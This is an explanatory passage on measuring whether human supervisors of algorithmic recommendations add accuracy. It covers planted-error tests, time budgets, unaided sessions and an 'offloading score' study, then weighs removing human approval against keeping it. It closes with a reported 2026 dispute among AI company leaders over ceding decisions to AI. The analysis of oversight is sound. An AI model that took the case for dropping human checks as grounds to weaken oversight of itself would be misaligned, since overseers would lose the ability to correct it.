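The simplest test is for a supervisor to compare the log of past decisions with the machine's recommendations and count the differences. If a trader changed 12 of 400 recommendations, those 12 changes are the trader's entire direct effect, and the supervisor can score them like any other overrides. If the trader changed none, there may have been nothing to correct, or the trader may have been unable to correct the machine's errors.

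Planted errors show which of those two explanations is right. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener it was a test. A trading firm could add a wrong recommendation to the queue and block the order if the trader approves it. A football team should do this only in practice, because it can't take back a play.

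The tester also has to count how often the person rejects good advice. Someone who rejects 12 of 20 planted errors and 8 of 80 good recommendations can tell them apart. Someone who rejects 48 of the 80 good recommendations may catch the same 12 errors, but does so by rejecting 60% of all the advice.

A few planted errors can reveal a serious problem but not measure it precisely. If a person misses all ten, their true catch rate could be as high as 26%, by the usual 95% standard. If they miss all 20 out of 20, it is probably below 14%. Planting many errors at once would collect the evidence faster, but people check more carefully when they expect mistakes, so they would catch more than they do in everyday work. If one recommendation in every 50 contains a planted error, testing a person on 20 errors takes 1,000 decisions.

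A third test compares the time available with the time a check takes. If a trader has 15 seconds per recommendation and a proper check takes 45, the trader can check at most one in three. If a check catches 60% of errors, the trader will catch no more than 20% overall. At Citigroup, reading all 711 warnings at two seconds each would have taken almost 24 minutes. This test is easy to run and can show that there is too little time for a meaningful check, but people who have enough time may still not check.

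The fourth test is to remove the advice for a session. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. They consistently did worse afterwards than their results with the AI suggested. In the last phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though people who ask for help may be slower to begin with. Comparing each person's score with their own earlier unaided score avoids that problem.

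Practice records cannot replace such a session. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and looked for a pattern that AI help would leave, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT came out, users with more of this pattern gained less in the site's ratings. This was not true of users who had qualified for supervised contests that ban AI. Among contestants who had started since AI tools arrived, those who moved further towards the pattern tended to do better in these contests, though the link was statistically weak.

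Yao interprets the pattern to mean that some people practised with the AI while others let it do the practice for them, and that only the supervised contest could distinguish the two groups. The study did not observe AI use directly, so some of the pattern may have had other causes.

### The offloading score

These tests show whether a person can catch errors or work alone, but not how much of the thinking they hand over on an ordinary day. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, propose a way to measure that. Software records someone's keystrokes, clicks and screen while they work and divides the work into steps. A language model then picks out the steps where AI helped, and estimates how an average person would have done each of them without it. If the person took n steps and would have needed m without the AI:

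Offloading score = (m − n) / m

Suppose someone completes a task in six steps, using AI for two of them, and each of those two would have taken three steps without it. The whole task would have taken ten steps without AI, so the score is (10 − 6)/10, or 0.4. A score of 0 means the AI saved no steps, and a score close to 1 means it saved nearly all of them.

The researchers tested the score on 40 experienced freelance programmers who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four.

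| Measure | One hour | Four hours | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | Unlikely (p = 0.018) |
| Share of code that came from AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | Possibly (p = 0.072) |
| Self-reported mental effort | 3.63 | 3.56 | Very possibly (p = 0.881) |

Programmers with one hour also more often reused the AI's output directly (25.6% of labelled interactions compared with 11.9%) and less often rejected it (15.6% compared with 22.8%).

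Padmakumar and colleagues treat the higher score under time pressure as evidence that their measure works, because they consider it established that people rely on tools more when short of time. This support is weaker than it appears, because the experiments with alien puzzles, tissue images and chatbots had less consistent results. Better support is that people who judged samples of the model's estimated steps found more than 85% of them plausible.

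A high offloading score is not necessarily bad. The researchers asked each programmer ten questions about how their own application worked. Across the whole group, higher offloading scores went with slightly worse answers (a correlation of −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out a cluster of 11 people who had offloaded a lot but still understood their code. Some of those 11 had used the AI to learn how to build features they could not have built alone. Removing people because they don't fit a pattern strengthens it, so the second figure is worth following up but is not a reliable estimate.

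The score would be hard to use at a chessboard or on a touchline, because thinking produces no clicks to record. A player who thinks for a minute before accepting the engine's move may press the same key as one who accepts it at once. The score suits work like a trader's preparation, where people search, calculate and compare on a screen before they decide. Even there, it measures how much work the machine saved, so planted errors are still needed to find out whether the person would notice a mistake.

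### The case against a human who adds no accuracy

If an organisation runs these tests and finds that its decisions would be at least as accurate without human approval, some people would remove that step and others would keep it anyway.

The first argument for removing human involvement is that it can add errors. The coach who turned a model's 98 right decisions into 94 acted in good faith, but his team would lose games because of it. In medicine or bail decisions, such errors harm patients and defendants, who did not choose to accept less accuracy for the sake of human involvement.

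The second argument is that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A trader with 15 seconds to approve each order gives the firm someone to blame but very little protection from errors.

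A nominal check can also make a system less safe. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, argued in 2022 that governments use human oversight to justify algorithms they should not be using, even though evidence suggests people are poor overseers. If everyone believes a person is checking the machine, there is less pressure to test the machine itself.

### The case for keeping the decision human

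People who would keep the human decision can reply that average accuracy leaves out the worst failures. A test on ordinary cases says little about an event that occurs once in 10,000 decisions, and a person may stop a disaster that nobody thought to program against. Let C be what human involvement costs per decision in ordinary mistakes, r the chance of an unforeseen failure, s the chance that the person stops it, and L the loss if they do not. The person is worth keeping when:

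r × s × L > C

If an ordinary mistake loses one unit, the coach who makes four extra mistakes in 100 decisions loses an extra 0.04 units per decision. If one decision in 10,000 would lose 1,000 units, a person who prevents half of those losses saves 0.05 units per decision and is worth keeping, but preventing only a third saves 0.033, which doesn't make up for the extra mistakes.

Nobody knows s, and planted errors test only the failures that someone has thought of. The two trading disasters give conflicting evidence, since Knight's staff watched their system lose money for 45 minutes, while Citigroup's trader found and cancelled the faulty order after missing it twice. Both cases also suggest that a person who can stop the machine, but does not approve each decision, may prevent some of the large losses without adding as many small ones.

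Accountability is a separate reason, because a person can explain a decision, answer questions about it and lose their job over it, and may take more care as a result. Without such a person, an organisation could say that nobody decided. This is a strong reason to name someone responsible, but that person need not be the one who approves each recommendation. After the Citigroup error, the regulators fined the bank, whose managers had chosen the limits and the staffing with days or months to think, rather than the minutes the trader had.

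Of the arguments for keeping a human decision-maker, legitimacy depends least on accuracy. A defendant may reasonably want a judge who can listen and change their mind, even if an algorithm predicts misconduct better. With some exceptions, European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Under the regulators' guidance, token human involvement is not enough, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

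Chess organisers ban engines because the purpose of the game is to find out which person plays better. A football league could limit coaches' use of models for the same reason, even if this led to worse decisions. The argument doesn't apply to trading, because people don't watch traders for the quality of the contest.

Accountability and legitimacy can therefore justify a human decision that adds no accuracy, but only if the person could really have decided otherwise. When the tests show they could not, the organisation can give them more time and information, or stop telling people that a human made the decision.

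### The argument among AI companies

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies had a similar dispute in public over much larger decisions. Axios reported on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expect people to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases they should. The article also cited earlier comments by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions.

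Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its story.

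Amodei also distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Fourth-down choices and stock orders are tasks. Someone can score the results, and a team or firm that dislikes them can go back to making the decisions itself the following week. A bail decision is harder to classify, because it is both a prediction about one person and an exercise of the state's power.

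The distinction is also less secure than it looks, because an organisation can take a task back only while it still has people who can do it. A trading firm that has let an algorithm place every order for ten years may have nobody left who remembers how to trade by hand. Regular sessions without the algorithm would show the firm whether it could still take over, and give its traders some of the practice they need.
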